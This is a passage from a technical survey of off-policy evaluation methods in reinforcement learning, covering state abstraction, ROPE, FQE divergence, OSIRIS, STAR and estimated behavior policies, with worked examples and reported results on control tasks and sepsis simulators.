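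Allen and colleagues developed the inverse-model and density-ratio losses for policy learning, to learn a Markov state abstraction without rewards or a model that predicts the next state. They show that the inverse model alone is not enough. Suppose, for example, that a process moves through three states in a fixed cycle, whatever the action, and the behavior policy acts at random. Merging the first two states does not affect the inverse-model loss, because no pair of states carries any information about the action. Yet the grouped process is not Markov, since the group that follows the merged one depends on whether the process has just entered it. The density-ratio loss prevents this merger because its classifier performs better when the states are separate and it can use the fixed order of the cycle.

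The behavior loss becomes harder to define after a forward step. If that step drops a feature that influenced the old policy's choices, the choices may appear to depend on earlier codes as well as the current one. The behavior network then needs the whole history in theory, but Hao and colleagues give it only the two preceding steps, which may be too few. Allen and colleagues describe a process with four states and two actions in which merging two states hides a difference that lasts as long as the agent repeats the same action. After $N$ repetitions, predicting the next transition requires remembering what happened $N+1$ steps ago.

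Repeating the same kind of step may merge no more states, because those it could merge are already merged. Alternating forward and backward steps can merge more. The one-step example with a three-part state shows this, and Hao and colleagues extend it to many steps. In a clinical version of the longer example, the parts are the stage of a disease, the patient's pain and a laboratory marker. Pain and the marker each depend on the stage. The reward depends on pain and treatment, doctors choose the treatment by looking at the marker, and the next stage depends on the current stage and the treatment. The target policy ignores all three parts. A forward step keeps stage and pain, a backward step keeps stage and marker, and alternating the two keeps only the stage. Dropping pain is safe even though it affects the reward, because among patients at the same stage, pain is unrelated to the doctors'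 choice of treatment.

### What repeated abstraction does to the error

For a grouping that is Markov and satisfies $\pi$-irrelevance, Hao and colleagues derive the mean squared error of the doubly robust estimator. With $N$ trajectories of $T$ steps each, it is

$$\underbrace{\frac1N\operatorname{Var}\big[V_\phi(\phi(S_1))\big]}_{\text{starting states}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{NT(1-\gamma)^2}\operatorname{Var}\big[w_\phi(\phi(S),A)\,\delta\big]}_{\text{noise along the trajectory}}+\text{remainder}$$

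where $V_\phi$ is the target policy's value from an abstract state and $\delta=R+\gamma V_\phi(\phi(S'))-Q_\phi(\phi(S),A)$ is the one-step prediction error. The remainder comes from errors in learning $Q_\phi$ and $w_\phi$. The same formula holds for FQE and MIS when both functions are linear in the same features, since the three estimators then coincide.

As trajectories get longer, the noise along them averages out, but the variance from the starting states remains. The value of an abstract state is the average value of the original states in its group, and by the law of total variance, these averages vary no more than the original values do. A further Markov abstraction averages the values again, so it cannot raise the error from the starting states.

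The remainder shrinks too. If $Q_\phi$ and $w_\phi$ are lookup tables over $|\mathcal X|$ abstract states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, their errors are at most of the order $|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|/\sqrt{NT}$ and $|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|/\sqrt N$, respectively, so halving the number of abstract states halves both bounds. For SIS, the variance bound depends on the average squared product of the action-probability ratios, and averaging within groups cannot increase that either.

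Hao and colleagues summarize the theorem by saying that "finer" abstractions have lower error, where "finer" means a *smaller* abstract state space. This is the opposite of common usage, in which a finer grouping has more groups.

The theorem also implies that only a backward step can reduce the variance from the starting states. If a forward step meets its conditions, the states it groups already have equal values, so averaging those values leaves this variance unchanged. A forward step can still help by averaging the ratios, as in TwoPath, and by shrinking the tables.

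The reduction is also guaranteed only for very long trajectories. Suppose each state contains a number that is −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of everything else, and the reward equals that number. The behavior policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the target policy always takes the same one. A backward step may drop the number because it is independent of the past and of the behavior policy's choices. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the remainder ignored, the error is $(1+162/T)/N$ if the evaluator keeps the number and $(200/T)/N$ if the evaluator drops it.

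With 100 steps per trajectory, dropping the number reduces the error from $2.62/N$ to $2/N$. With 10 steps, dropping it raises the error from $17.2/N$ to $20/N$, because the number would have explained much of the noise in the rewards. The two errors are equal at 38 steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, they are equal at 398 steps, far more than the sepsis records, which covered at most 18 steps per patient.

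### Experiments in four environments

Hao and colleagues tested the method on two simple control problems, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft), and on two Atari games. They added 296 irrelevant features to the CartPole state and 292 to the LunarLander state, bringing each to 300 dimensions. Each Atari game's state was a list of 128 numbers.

| Environment | Dimensions in the iterative procedure | Dimensions after a single step | Log sizes |
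|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 300 → 100 → 6 | 100 | 200 to 2,000 |
| LunarLander | 300 → 100 → 50 → 20 → 6 | 10 | 5,000 to 15,000 |
| Atlantis | 128 → 80 → 50 → 20 → 8 | 20 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Space Invaders | 128 → 80 → 50 → 10 → 8 | 20 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

The behavior policy followed the target policy but took a random action with probability 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. The results are averages over 30 trials. Hao and colleagues compared their procedure with a single forward step, a single backward step, the original method of Allen and colleagues, and an autoencoder, which compresses states so that another network can reconstruct them. They ran FQE on the codes from each of these and on the original states. The last baseline, STAR, is the method from *Abstract Reward Processes* and has its own importance-sampling estimator.

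The iterative procedure had the lowest root mean squared error in most settings of CartPole, LunarLander and Atlantis. In Space Invaders it came second to STAR, which was the worst method in the other three environments. FQE on the original states did worse than FQE on any of the learned codes.

This is good evidence that compression helps FQE when most of the state is irrelevant and the two policies are similar. Even at the highest rate of random actions, the old policy in CartPole matched the target policy about three quarters of the time. The evidence that repeating the steps helps is weaker, because the single-step codes were also larger. In CartPole, the single-step codes had 100 dimensions and the iterative codes had 6, so the smaller final code could account for the improvement. The experiments tested the new codes only with FQE, although the theory covers four estimators.

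Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their error formula takes the abstraction as given, leaving out the errors made in learning it, and that they have no rule for choosing the number of rounds. More rounds give a smaller code, but errors may accumulate because each encoder works only from the previous one's output. They used four rounds for the Atari games because the results were good, but an evaluator without access to the true value could not judge that.

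### A distance between state-action pairs

Pavse and Hanna took a different approach in their 2023 work on FQE. Their method, ROPE, learns codes for pairs of a state and an action, and places two pairs close together if they have similar consequences under the target policy. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for two such pairs. Their distance is

$$d(z_1,z_2)=|r(z_1)-r(z_2)|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(Z_1',Z_2')\big]$$

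where $Z_1'$ and $Z_2'$ are the pairs that come next. The two next states are independent, and the target policy chooses the action in each. The encoder learns codes whose distances match this equation on the logged transitions. Because the algorithm draws the next actions in the original next states, it avoids the problem of the missing policy that arose in AntUMaze. It needs no action-probability ratios either.

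The distance is never smaller than the difference between the two Q-values, so pairs at distance zero have equal Q-values. But pairs with equal Q-values can have a nonzero distance. In example B, states $u$ and $v$ both have a Q-value of 1 but receive the reward at different times. Their distance is 2, so ROPE would keep them apart.

Measuring distance between state-action pairs also prevents some harmful mergers. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. In each state, a policy chooses evenly between an action worth 0 and an action worth 1, but the action worth 1 differs between the states. A standard distance between states compares average rewards, so it is zero here even though the policy behaves differently in the two states. The paper proposes a distance much like ROPE's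 and tests it on learning policies, not on OPE.

Pavse and Hanna prove that if the evaluator groups state-action pairs within a radius $\epsilon$ and computes everything else exactly, the policy's estimated value is off by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is $200\epsilon$. Returns cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.5. Randomness makes a small radius hard to achieve, because the distance compares next states drawn independently for the two pairs. For example, if an action leads to a final reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the pair is at distance $0.5\gamma$ from itself.

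Pavse and Hanna tested ROPE on nine logs of a million transitions each, from three simulated robots. The "random" logs came from a random policy and the "medium" logs from a mediocre one. In the "medium-expert" logs, half the data came from the target policy. The table gives the error relative to the gap between the target policy's value and a random policy's, so guessing the random policy's value would score 1. The middle column is for a 2022 method by Chang and colleagues that learns features suited to the Bellman equation.

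| Log | FQE on original pairs | Chang and colleagues' features | ROPE with FQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 0.807 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 0.770 | 0.830 | 0.247 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 0.374 | 0.685 | 0.078 |
| Walker2D, random | diverged | 1.022 | 0.879 |
| Walker2D, medium | diverged | 0.953 | 0.462 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | diverged | 0.962 | 0.252 |
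| Hopper, random | diverged | diverged | 0.680 |
| Hopper, medium | diverged | 61.2 | 0.208 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | diverged | 9.08 | 0.192 |

ROPE had the lowest error on eight of the nine logs. On the random logs, however, its scores of 0.68 to 0.99 are not much better than the guess, and plain FQE did better on HalfCheetah. Pavse and Hanna explain that rewards vary little in random logs. The reward differences are then close to zero, which can make all the codes nearly identical. Sepsis records carry a similar risk, because every reward before death or discharge is zero.

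Pavse and Hanna also report the best scores they found after tuning, which requires the true value, but ROPE was not very sensitive to tuning. In a test across many settings, nearly all of its runs had an error of 2 or less, while no run of plain FQE got below 10. Restricting the regression targets to the range of possible returns also stopped FQE from diverging, though its training remained unstable.

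### Why FQE can diverge on good features

FQE's failures on six of the nine logs fit a pattern that Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) had already documented in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*. They used FQE to fit a linear Q-function to features from neural networks trained on the same task. For a two-legged walking robot, they started with a million samples collected by the target policy. Adding samples from random trajectories broadened the log's coverage but made the estimates worse.

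Their analysis shows how the errors grow. Suppose some parameter vector $\theta^*$ gives the correct Q-function exactly. The error after round $k$ then satisfies, apart from a small regularization term,

$$\theta_k-\theta^*=\gamma L\,(\theta_{k-1}-\theta^*)+\text{noise}$$

where the matrix $L$ describes how the features of logged pairs relate to those of the pairs that follow under the target policy. With a single feature $f$, $L$ is the average of $f(S,A)\,f(S',A')$ divided by the average of $f(S,A)^2$. If $f$ is 1 on the logged pairs and 2 on the pairs that follow, $L$ is 2. At $\gamma=0.9$, each round multiplies the error by 1.8, and twenty rounds multiply it by about 127,000. Data from the target policy would include the pairs on which $f$ is 2, which would raise the denominator and keep $L$ down. Random trajectories dilute that data.

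An encoder can therefore preserve everything needed to express $Q^\pi$ and still make FQE unstable, unless its features can also express every regression target. Wang and colleagues call this condition policy completeness.

A lookup table over groups is always stable, even if the grouping is invalid. Its matrix $L$ contains the proportions of logged transitions that lead from one group to another, so multiplying by $L$ only averages errors, and $\gamma$ then shrinks them. Hao and colleagues assume such tables when they bound the errors in $Q_\phi$ and $w_\phi$. In their experiments, however, a neural network takes continuous codes as input, so stability is no longer guaranteed. ROPE also uses continuous codes, and Pavse and Hanna leave open why ROPE diverges so much less often.

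### Noise that is easy to predict

An encoder may also keep information it should discard. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) reports that encoders trained for bisimulation are sensitive to noise that is correlated over time, and attributes this to the network that predicts the next code. The paper is about controlling robots, but the forward step of Hao and colleagues relies on the same kind of network.

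Both sets of conditions would allow the encoder to drop a slowly drifting sensor, but the losses favor keeping it. The sensor's present reading predicts its next one well, so including it in the code adds little to the transition loss. Including it also makes the codes more varied, which lowers the penalty against collapse. In the backward step, similar readings help the classifier recognize consecutive states. Only the limited size of the code favors dropping the sensor. Keeping it does not make the estimate invalid, but it uses up space in the code and leaves more for FQE to learn.

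The irrelevant features in the padded CartPole and LunarLander states were noise of this kind, since each depended on its own previous value. The iterative procedure's low errors there suggest that estimates can be accurate despite such noise, but they do not show how much of the noise remained in the codes.

Bastankhah and colleagues also found that codes trained with an inverse model keep noise if the policy that collected the data reacted to it. This is a defect in robot control but can be useful in OPE, because a feature that influenced that policy's choices may also affect the outcome, and dropping it would then introduce confounding.

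### Selecting variables instead of learning a code

A code of eight numbers gives a doctor no way to tell which measurements it has dropped. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the original variables and select a few of them. They model the Q-function as a sum of curves, one for each variable:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\alpha_a+\sum_{k=1}^{d}q_{k,a}(s_k)$$

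The method assumes that most of the $d$ curves are zero. It builds each curve from a set of simple basis functions and penalizes the set as a whole, so a variable's basis functions enter or leave the model together. A screening procedure returns a reduced list that contains all the relevant variables with high probability.

The bound on the estimation error depends on the number of relevant variables and on $\log d$, where $d$ is the total number of variables. Increasing $d$ from 300 to 90,000 only doubles $\log d$. The guarantee also holds for a few trajectories if they are long enough, which suits data from a few patients monitored over a long period.

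Zhao and colleagues give two situations in which a few variables are enough. In the first, the rewards and the transitions of the selected variables depend only on those variables, and so does the target policy. Grouping states that agree on the selected variables then satisfies both model-irrelevance and $\pi$-irrelevance. In the second, the selected variables determine the rewards and the probabilities of the *entire* next state. The target policy may then use any variable, because the selected ones already determine how likely each of its future actions is.

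The additive form leaves out interactions between variables. In CartPole, a pole leaning to the right is more likely to fall if it is also moving to the right, so the effect of its angle depends on its velocity. An extreme example is a Q-value that is the product of two independent variables, each −1 or 1 with equal probability. Neither variable alone helps predict the Q-value, so the best additive fit sets both curves to zero and discards both variables, even though together they determine the Q-value.

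## Importance sampling with ratios kept on the original states

In example A, importance sampling gave the wrong value with grouped ratios and the right one with the original ratios. An evaluator who still has the original action probabilities can compute $\pi/b$ on the original states and use a grouping for other purposes, such as deciding which ratios matter or building a small model from data that are already correctly weighted. The grouping then no longer distorts the ratios, but the estimator again multiplies many of them together, and the evaluator has to shorten these products without reintroducing the bias.

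### Dropping ratios where the action does not matter

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies a trajectory's whole return by the product of all its ratios. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation*, point out that this product depends on the trajectory's length as well as its actions. Each ratio averages 1 over the logged data, but its logarithm averages less than zero wherever the two policies differ. In the reminder app, the ratio is 1.6 or 0.4 with equal probability. After thirty evenings, the mean of the product is still 1, but the median is about 0.001. Short trajectories therefore tend to dominate the estimate, as short hospital stays did in Gottesman and colleagues' count.

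The estimator that Shen and colleagues propose, OSIRIS, sets the ratio to 1 in every state where the choice of action makes no difference to the expected return. Such a state is "irrelevant": $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same for every action $a$. Let $\theta(s)$ be 0 in irrelevant states and 1 in all others, and let $G_i$ be the return of trajectory $i$. The estimate is

$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i\prod_t\rho(S_t,A_t)^{\theta(S_t)}$$

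where the ratios that remain still come from the original states.

If $\theta$ is correct, this estimate is unbiased. To prove it, define a policy $\pi'$ that follows the target policy in relevant states and the behavior policy in irrelevant ones. The value of a state under the target policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the target policy's actions. In an irrelevant state, any other action probabilities give the same average, so in every state

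$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V^\pi(s')\Big)$$

This is the Bellman equation for $\pi'$, and its only solution is the value function of $\pi'$, so the two policies have the same value. The ratio $\pi'/b$ equals $\rho$ in relevant states and 1 in irrelevant ones, so OSIRIS is ordinary importance sampling with $\pi'$ as the target policy and is therefore unbiased. OSIRIS also requires less coverage in the log, because in irrelevant states $\pi'$ takes only actions that the old policy took.

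In example B, both actions at $s_0$ have a Q-value of 1. OSIRIS gives every episode weight 1 and estimates a value of exactly 1 from any sample. The original ratios, 0.625 and 2.5, average out to 1 only over many episodes.

Dropping ratios usually lowers the variance, but it can also raise it. Write $A$ for the product of the dropped ratios in a trajectory and $B$ for the product of those that remain. When $\theta$ is correct, the variance formula of Shen and colleagues simplifies to

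$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{ordinary})-\operatorname{Var}(\text{OSIRIS})=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_b\big[(BG)^2(A^2-1)\big]$$

The average of $A^2$ is at least 1, so the difference is positive unless large returns tend to come with small values of $A$. For example, suppose one action in a state always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The state is irrelevant because both actions have the same expected reward. If the target policy always takes the certain reward, keeping the ratio lowers the variance, because it gives zero weight to data from the risky action.

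### Finding the irrelevant states

In practice the evaluator has to estimate $\theta$. For each state, Shen and colleagues compute the return from every logged visit onward and multiply it by the remaining ratios. They split the results by whether the ratio at the visit exceeded 1 and compare the two means with a t-test at significance level $\alpha$. If the test finds no difference, they drop the ratio at that state. Setting $\alpha=1$ keeps every ratio, while $\alpha=0$ drops them all and makes the estimate the average return in the log, which is the old policy's value.

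In a small log, the test misses many states that matter. Missing a state replaces the target policy's average of $Q^\pi$ there with the old policy's average, so many misses move the estimate toward the old policy's value. Using the same trajectories for the test and the estimate introduces a second bias. The proof assumes $\theta$ is fixed in advance, so the product of the dropped ratios averages 1. If a trajectory's own data affect which of its ratios are dropped, that average can differ from 1. Choosing $\theta$ for each trajectory using only the other trajectories avoids this bias.

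The published test is also flawed because the "remaining ratios" include the ratio of the action being tested, so the lists estimate $\rho(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$ instead of $Q^\pi(s,a)$. In example B, one list would contain only 0.625 and the other only 2.5, so the test would wrongly keep the ratio at $s_0$. This only increases variance, but wrongly dropping a ratio causes bias. If two actions have ratios of 1.6 and 0.4 and Q-values of 1 and 4, both products are 1.6, so the test cannot detect the difference in Q-values with any amount of data, contrary to the paper's consistency theorem. With the reminder app's probabilities, the state's true value is $0.8\times1+0.2\times4=1.6$, but dropping the ratio gives 2.5. Starting the product one step later corrects both mistakes.

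Shen and colleagues tested OSIRIS on two versions of a grid world and two control problems. In the grid world, an agent wanders through a corridor that gives no reward and then reaches an exit worth 5 or −5. The old policy acts at random half of the time, and the target policy does so a tenth of the time. In the second version, the old policy wanders less in the corridor. The table gives root mean squared errors over 200 trials, with 25 trajectories per log in the grid worlds and 50 in the other tasks.

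| Task | Ordinary importance sampling | WIS | OSIRIS | Weighted OSIRIS | MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, much wandering | 6.9 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Grid world, less wandering | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Cart Pole | 10,211 | 1,086 | 3,986 | 809 | 1,153 |
| Lunar Lander | 771 | 24.1 | 55.3 | 25.7 | 144 |

OSIRIS did much better than ordinary importance sampling in three of the four tasks. Its weighted version did better than WIS in two tasks and worse in the other two. In the first grid world, OSIRIS's average estimate was 1.3, while the target policy's value was about 4.3, so most of its error was bias. When Shen and colleagues marked the corridor as irrelevant by hand, the errors fell to 2.3 for OSIRIS and 1.5 for the weighted version. Dropping the right ratios evidently helps, but 25 trajectories are too few to identify them reliably.

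Cart Pole and Lunar Lander have continuous states, which rarely recur exactly. Shen and colleagues grouped the states into bins for the t-test but computed the ratios from the original states. This is safer than computing the ratios from the bins, but binning can still obscure differences between states in the same bin. In example A, a model fitted to the grouped log gives both actions the same Q-value, so an evaluator relying on it would drop the very ratios that correct the estimate.

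### Accepting a small bias

Few real states are exactly irrelevant. Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, let the evaluator drop ratios that matter only slightly. Because the dropped product $A$ averages 1 for any set of states fixed in advance,

$$\mathbb{E}_b[BG]=J(\pi)-\operatorname{Cov}_b(A,BG)$$

and the covariance is the entire bias. In return, the bound on the variance grows exponentially with the largest number of *kept* ratios in a trajectory, and no longer with the trajectory's full length.

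Bossens and Thomas give two ways to choose which states to drop. The first searches for a set of states whose removal gives a low estimated error. This requires estimating the covariance, and that estimate contains $A$, the volatile product the evaluator wanted to avoid. The second fits a model to the log, computes Q-values from it, and drops a state if its actions never differ in value by more than $\epsilon$. With a perfect model, each dropped visit adds at most $\epsilon$ to the bias.

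The gain depends on how many such states the problem contains. In a task where an agent walks along a line and its choices matter only near the start and the ends, dropping ratios cut the mean squared error at the largest size from 0.303 to 0.003. In a taxi simulation with 2,000 states, dropping ratios had little effect on WIS, whose error fell from 8,234 to 7,949 at a horizon of 1,000 steps and rose from 441 to 473 at 250 steps.

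A model accurate enough to show that two actions have equal value may also be accurate enough to evaluate the policy directly. In the line task, doubly robust estimators had errors close to zero because the task was easy to model. Comparing two actions is still easier than evaluating a policy, since an error that affects both actions equally does not change the comparison.

### Merging histories that have the same future

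Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation*, keep the current ratio and average the past ones. They merge two histories if everything that follows, including actions, rewards and later states, has the same distribution, both under the target policy and under the behavior policy. For a class $z$ of merged histories at step $t$, the product of past ratios gives way to

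$$\frac{\mathbb{P}^\pi(Z_t=z)}{\mathbb{P}^b(Z_t=z)}=\mathbb{E}_b\Big[\prod_{j<t}\rho(S_j,A_j)\;\Big|\;Z_t=z\Big]$$

Suppose a shop recommends two products, and customers respond to the pair in the same way regardless of which product the system picked first. The old system picked them in either order with equal probability, and the new one always picks the same product first. The importance ratio is 2 when the old system picked that product first and 0 when it picked the other. If the two orders are merged, the ratio is 1 because both systems always recommend the same pair.

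The assumption is strict because merged histories must lead to each *original* next state with the same probability, whereas transition-irrelevance requires only equal probabilities of reaching each group of states. Each policy must also act the same way after all histories that are merged. This rules out the merger in example A, since the old policy acted differently in $u$ and $v$. If the classes consist of the current state and the step number, the method reduces to MIS for finite horizons. The variance guarantee applies to each step's contribution separately, so covariances between steps can still raise the variance of the total, as with Pavse and Hanna's estimator.

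The evaluator can estimate the merged ratio from a log by averaging the original products over all trajectories that reach the same class. This reduced the root mean squared error of WIS from 0.291 to 0.057 on a simulator of sepsis treatment, and from 0.053 to 0.027 on ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from the MIMIC-III records. Averaging doesn't help for a class that only one trajectory reaches, because the average is then that trajectory's own product.

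### STAR: reweighting first, grouping afterwards

STAR, the method from *Abstract Reward Processes*, gives a consistent estimate however the original states are grouped into finitely many abstract states. It builds a small Markov reward process, which has states, transitions and rewards but no actions, because the policy is already fixed.

With $\gamma=1$, let $N(x)$ be the expected number of visits to abstract state $x$ in an episode under the target policy. Define

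$$P(x,x')=\frac{\mathbb{E}^\pi[\text{moves from }x\text{ to }x']}{N(x)},\qquad R(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}^\pi[\text{total reward received in }x]}{N(x)}$$

The expected return of this process equals $J(\pi)$, whatever the grouped states have in common. Every visit to $x'$ is either the start of an episode or a move from some abstract state, so with $\eta(x')$ for the probability of starting in $x'$,

$$N(x')=\eta(x')+\sum_xN(x)\,P(x,x')$$

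Because episodes end, these equations have only one solution, so the small process has the right number of visits to every abstract state. Multiplying $N(x)$ by $R(x)$ gives the total reward received in $x$, and summing these totals over all abstract states gives $J(\pi)$. The derivation does not require the grouped states to be Markov.

The small process can describe individual episodes badly and still have the right average. In example B, every real episode earns 1 in total, but a simulated run of the small process can earn 0 or 2. The mean over simulated runs is still 1.

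The evaluator has no episodes from the target policy, so STAR estimates the process from reweighted data. Each logged step gets the weight $W_t=\prod_{j\le t}\rho(S_j,A_j)$, with ratios on the original states. The transition estimate is then

$$\hat P(x,x')=\frac{\sum W_t\,\mathbf{1}\{\phi(S_t)=x,\ \phi(S_{t+1})=x'\}}{\sum W_t\,\mathbf{1}\{\phi(S_t)=x\}}$$

with sums over all trajectories and steps. The estimate of $R(x)$ has the same denominator and the weighted rewards in the numerator. The weights turn expected counts under the old policy into expected counts under the new one, by the same cancellation as in SIS. As the log grows, the estimated process therefore converges to the true one. In example A, the reweighted log sends half of the weight to $g$, and STAR returns the correct 0.5.

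Model-irrelevance is unnecessary because the reweighted log already contains the target policy's mixture of original states within each group. That mixture was missing when MIS learned its ratios from grouped data. The proof still assumes that the evaluator knows the probability with which the old policy chose each logged action, and that this probability stays above some positive minimum wherever the target policy might take the action. It also assumes that episodes are independent and of bounded length.

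STAR includes two familiar methods as extreme cases. It becomes a weighted version of SIS when it uses a single abstract state and full weights, and it amounts to fitting a model on the original states when it groups no states and keeps only the latest ratio in each weight. Between these extremes, STAR pools steps from many trajectories, so each estimate uses more data.

Pooling does not remove the long products. In the earlier example of the robot in a corridor of 20 cells, the target policy always moves carefully, while the logging policy chose between careful and hurried movement by coin flip. A single hurried movement makes the weight zero for the rest of the trajectory. Even a robot that never stalls needs 20 steps to reach the end, and only about one logged trajectory in a million starts with 20 careful movements. An ordinary log would therefore contain no steps with a positive weight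 for the later cells, so STAR could not estimate the transitions there.

### What clipping the weights costs

STAR can limit how many ratios it multiplies together by clipping each weight to its $c$ most recent ratios. The same clipping in SIS would ignore any effect of older actions on the current reward. It does less harm in STAR because older actions can still affect the reward through the chain of abstract states.

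The remaining error depends on what the abstract states leave out. In the corridor, they leave out the robot's posture, which depends on its previous movement. With $c=1$, the weight corrects only the current movement, which does not affect whether the robot advances now. The estimated probability of advancing therefore stays at the log's 0.4, and the estimated value stays at 0.61. With $c=2$, the weight also corrects the previous movement, which determined the present posture. If we ignore the starting posture, the probability rises to 0.72 and the estimated value rises to the correct 0.76. The weights never exceed 4.

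*Abstract Reward Processes* contains a theorem that clipping causes no asymptotic bias if, under each policy, the last $c$ abstract states predict the next one as well as the whole history of abstract states. The corridor is a counterexample. After the first step, the robot advances with probability 0.4 under the old policy and 0.72 under the new one, regardless of the cells it occupied before. The condition therefore holds with $c=1$, but the estimate is wrong. The proof assumes that, given the recent abstract states, the dropped ratios are unrelated to the next transition. In the corridor, they are connected through the robot's posture, which the abstract state omits.

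An evaluator therefore cannot justify clipping by testing whether the grouped log depends on history. Model-irrelevance and $\pi$-irrelevance would make even $c=1$ safe, but STAR was designed not to require these conditions. Without them, clipping may make the estimate converge to the wrong value, while estimating without clipping may require far more data than the evaluator has.

### How STAR performed

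*Abstract Reward Processes* reports experiments on three simulated tasks, each with four log sizes and 200 trials. The groupings came from k-means with randomly chosen initial centers.

| Task | Steps per episode | Original states | Versions of STAR tried | Abstract states in the best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 50 | Continuous | 35 | 32 |
| ICU-Sepsis | Up to 120 | 747 | 25 | 16 |
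| Asterix, a small arcade game | Up to 75 | 400 | 25 | 8 |

The versions differed in the number of abstract states and in $c$, which ranged from 1 to 5. The best version had a lower mean squared error than every competing method in all twelve combinations of task and log size. On ICU-Sepsis, the best versions' errors were about a tenth of the best competitor's. The median version beat the competitors in seven of the twelve combinations.

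Picking the best version requires knowing the true value, so the median better indicates what a user could expect, and it lost in five cases. The paper offers no principled way to choose the grouping or $c$. Small values of $c$ did best on small logs, and the best value rose with the amount of data, as one would expect if clipping reduces variance but adds bias.

Other researchers have had mixed results with STAR. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, it was the best method in one environment and the worst in three. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on a sepsis simulator, STAR had a root mean squared error of 0.126, compared with 0.291 for WIS and 0.057 for their own method. STAR's bias was 0.124, so nearly all of its error was bias, which clipping can cause.

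The success on ICU-Sepsis also provides little evidence about the AI Clinician. The simulator is built so that patients move between 747 states and the behavior policy depends only on those states. For real patients, the original states are their full records, and the data don't include the probabilities with which doctors chose each action.

### When the behavior policy has to be estimated

Computer systems can log the probability of every action they take, but when doctors chose the actions, the evaluator has to estimate those probabilities by fitting a model of their choices. Small errors in the fit multiply across steps. If each ratio is 10% too high, the weight after the 18 steps of a sepsis record is 5.6 times too large. Fitting the model to clusters of patients is easier, but the ratios are then grouped again and have the same bias as before. The model should therefore use everything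 in the record that influenced the doctors.

Experiments by Hanna and colleagues found that importance sampling can be more accurate with an estimated behavior policy than with the true one, and more accurate still if the estimate depends on past states that the true policy ignored. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) explains why.

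Suppose an app flips a coin to decide whether to remind each of 100 users, and the target policy reminds everyone. Fifty users are keen and always practice after a reminder, while the other fifty never do, so the true value is 0.5. By chance, 30 keen users and 20 others get reminders. With the true ratio of $1/0.5=2$, the estimate is $30\times2/100=0.6$. Using the observed overall reminder rate gives the same estimate, because exactly half of the users got a reminder. But if the evaluator estimates the rate separately for keen users, it is $30/50$, the ratio is $50/30$, and the estimate is $30\times(50/30)/100=0.5$.

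The fitted probabilities correct for the accident that the coin favored keen users. Zhou and colleagues show that importance sampling with such fitted probabilities equals a doubly robust estimator whose reward model is a table of averages. With $\hat r(s,a)$ for the average logged reward, $\hat b$ for the fitted behavior policy and $\mathbb{E}_n$ for the average over the log,

$$\mathbb{E}_n\Big[\frac{\pi(A)}{\hat b(A\mid S)}R\Big]=\mathbb{E}_n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a)\,\hat r(S,a)+\frac{\pi(A)}{\hat b(A\mid S)}\big(R-\hat r(S,A)\big)\Big]$$

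The evaluator thus gets the benefit of a reward model without explicitly fitting one. In problems with many steps, the user's history has the same role as keenness. Even if a coin flip decides who gets tonight's reminder, the users who get it will by chance have somewhat different histories from those who don't.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the variance of ordinary importance sampling and SIS falls as the fitted policy uses more history. The variance of the doubly robust estimator with SIS weights also falls if its Q-function is wrong, but stays the same if the Q-function is correct. The variance of MIS rises, probably because MIS gets its low variance from averaging over histories, and history-dependent ratios undo some of that averaging. The analysis assumes that the family of fitted policies contains the true one and that its probabilities are bounded away from zero.

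The drawback is a larger bias in small samples. In an extreme case, the evaluator estimates action probabilities from a table of complete histories, and each history occurs only once. Every logged action then appears to have had probability 1, so each ratio equals the target policy's probability for that action. For the user with two reminders followed by an evening without one, the weight would be $0.8\times0.8\times0.2=0.128$ instead of 1.024.

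Including an unnecessary variable in the fitted behavior policy causes a bias that vanishes as the log grows, provided the model remains correct, but omitting a variable that influenced both the old policy and the outcome causes a bias that persists. *Abstract Reward Processes* suggests combining STAR with an estimated behavior policy, so that it would not need recorded probabilities. The results of Zhou and colleagues do not cover STAR, so it remains open how much history the estimated policy should use.

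## Grouping states that share Q-values: what is needed and how much data

Importance sampling on the original states needs the old policy's action probabilities, which hospital records don't contain. FQE doesn't need them. In example B, it returned the exact value because the grouped states had equal Q-values, even though their rewards and transitions differed. In general, Q-irrelevance alone is enough for FQE on grouped states to return the exact value if data is unlimited. With limited data, relying on Q-irrelevance alone can require exponentially more records than one would expect from the logged visit frequencies.

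### Averaging the Bellman equation within a group

Suppose $\phi$ satisfies Q-irrelevance, so that $Q^\pi(s,a)=q(\phi(s),a)$ for some function $q$ of the group and the action. The Bellman equation for an original state is then

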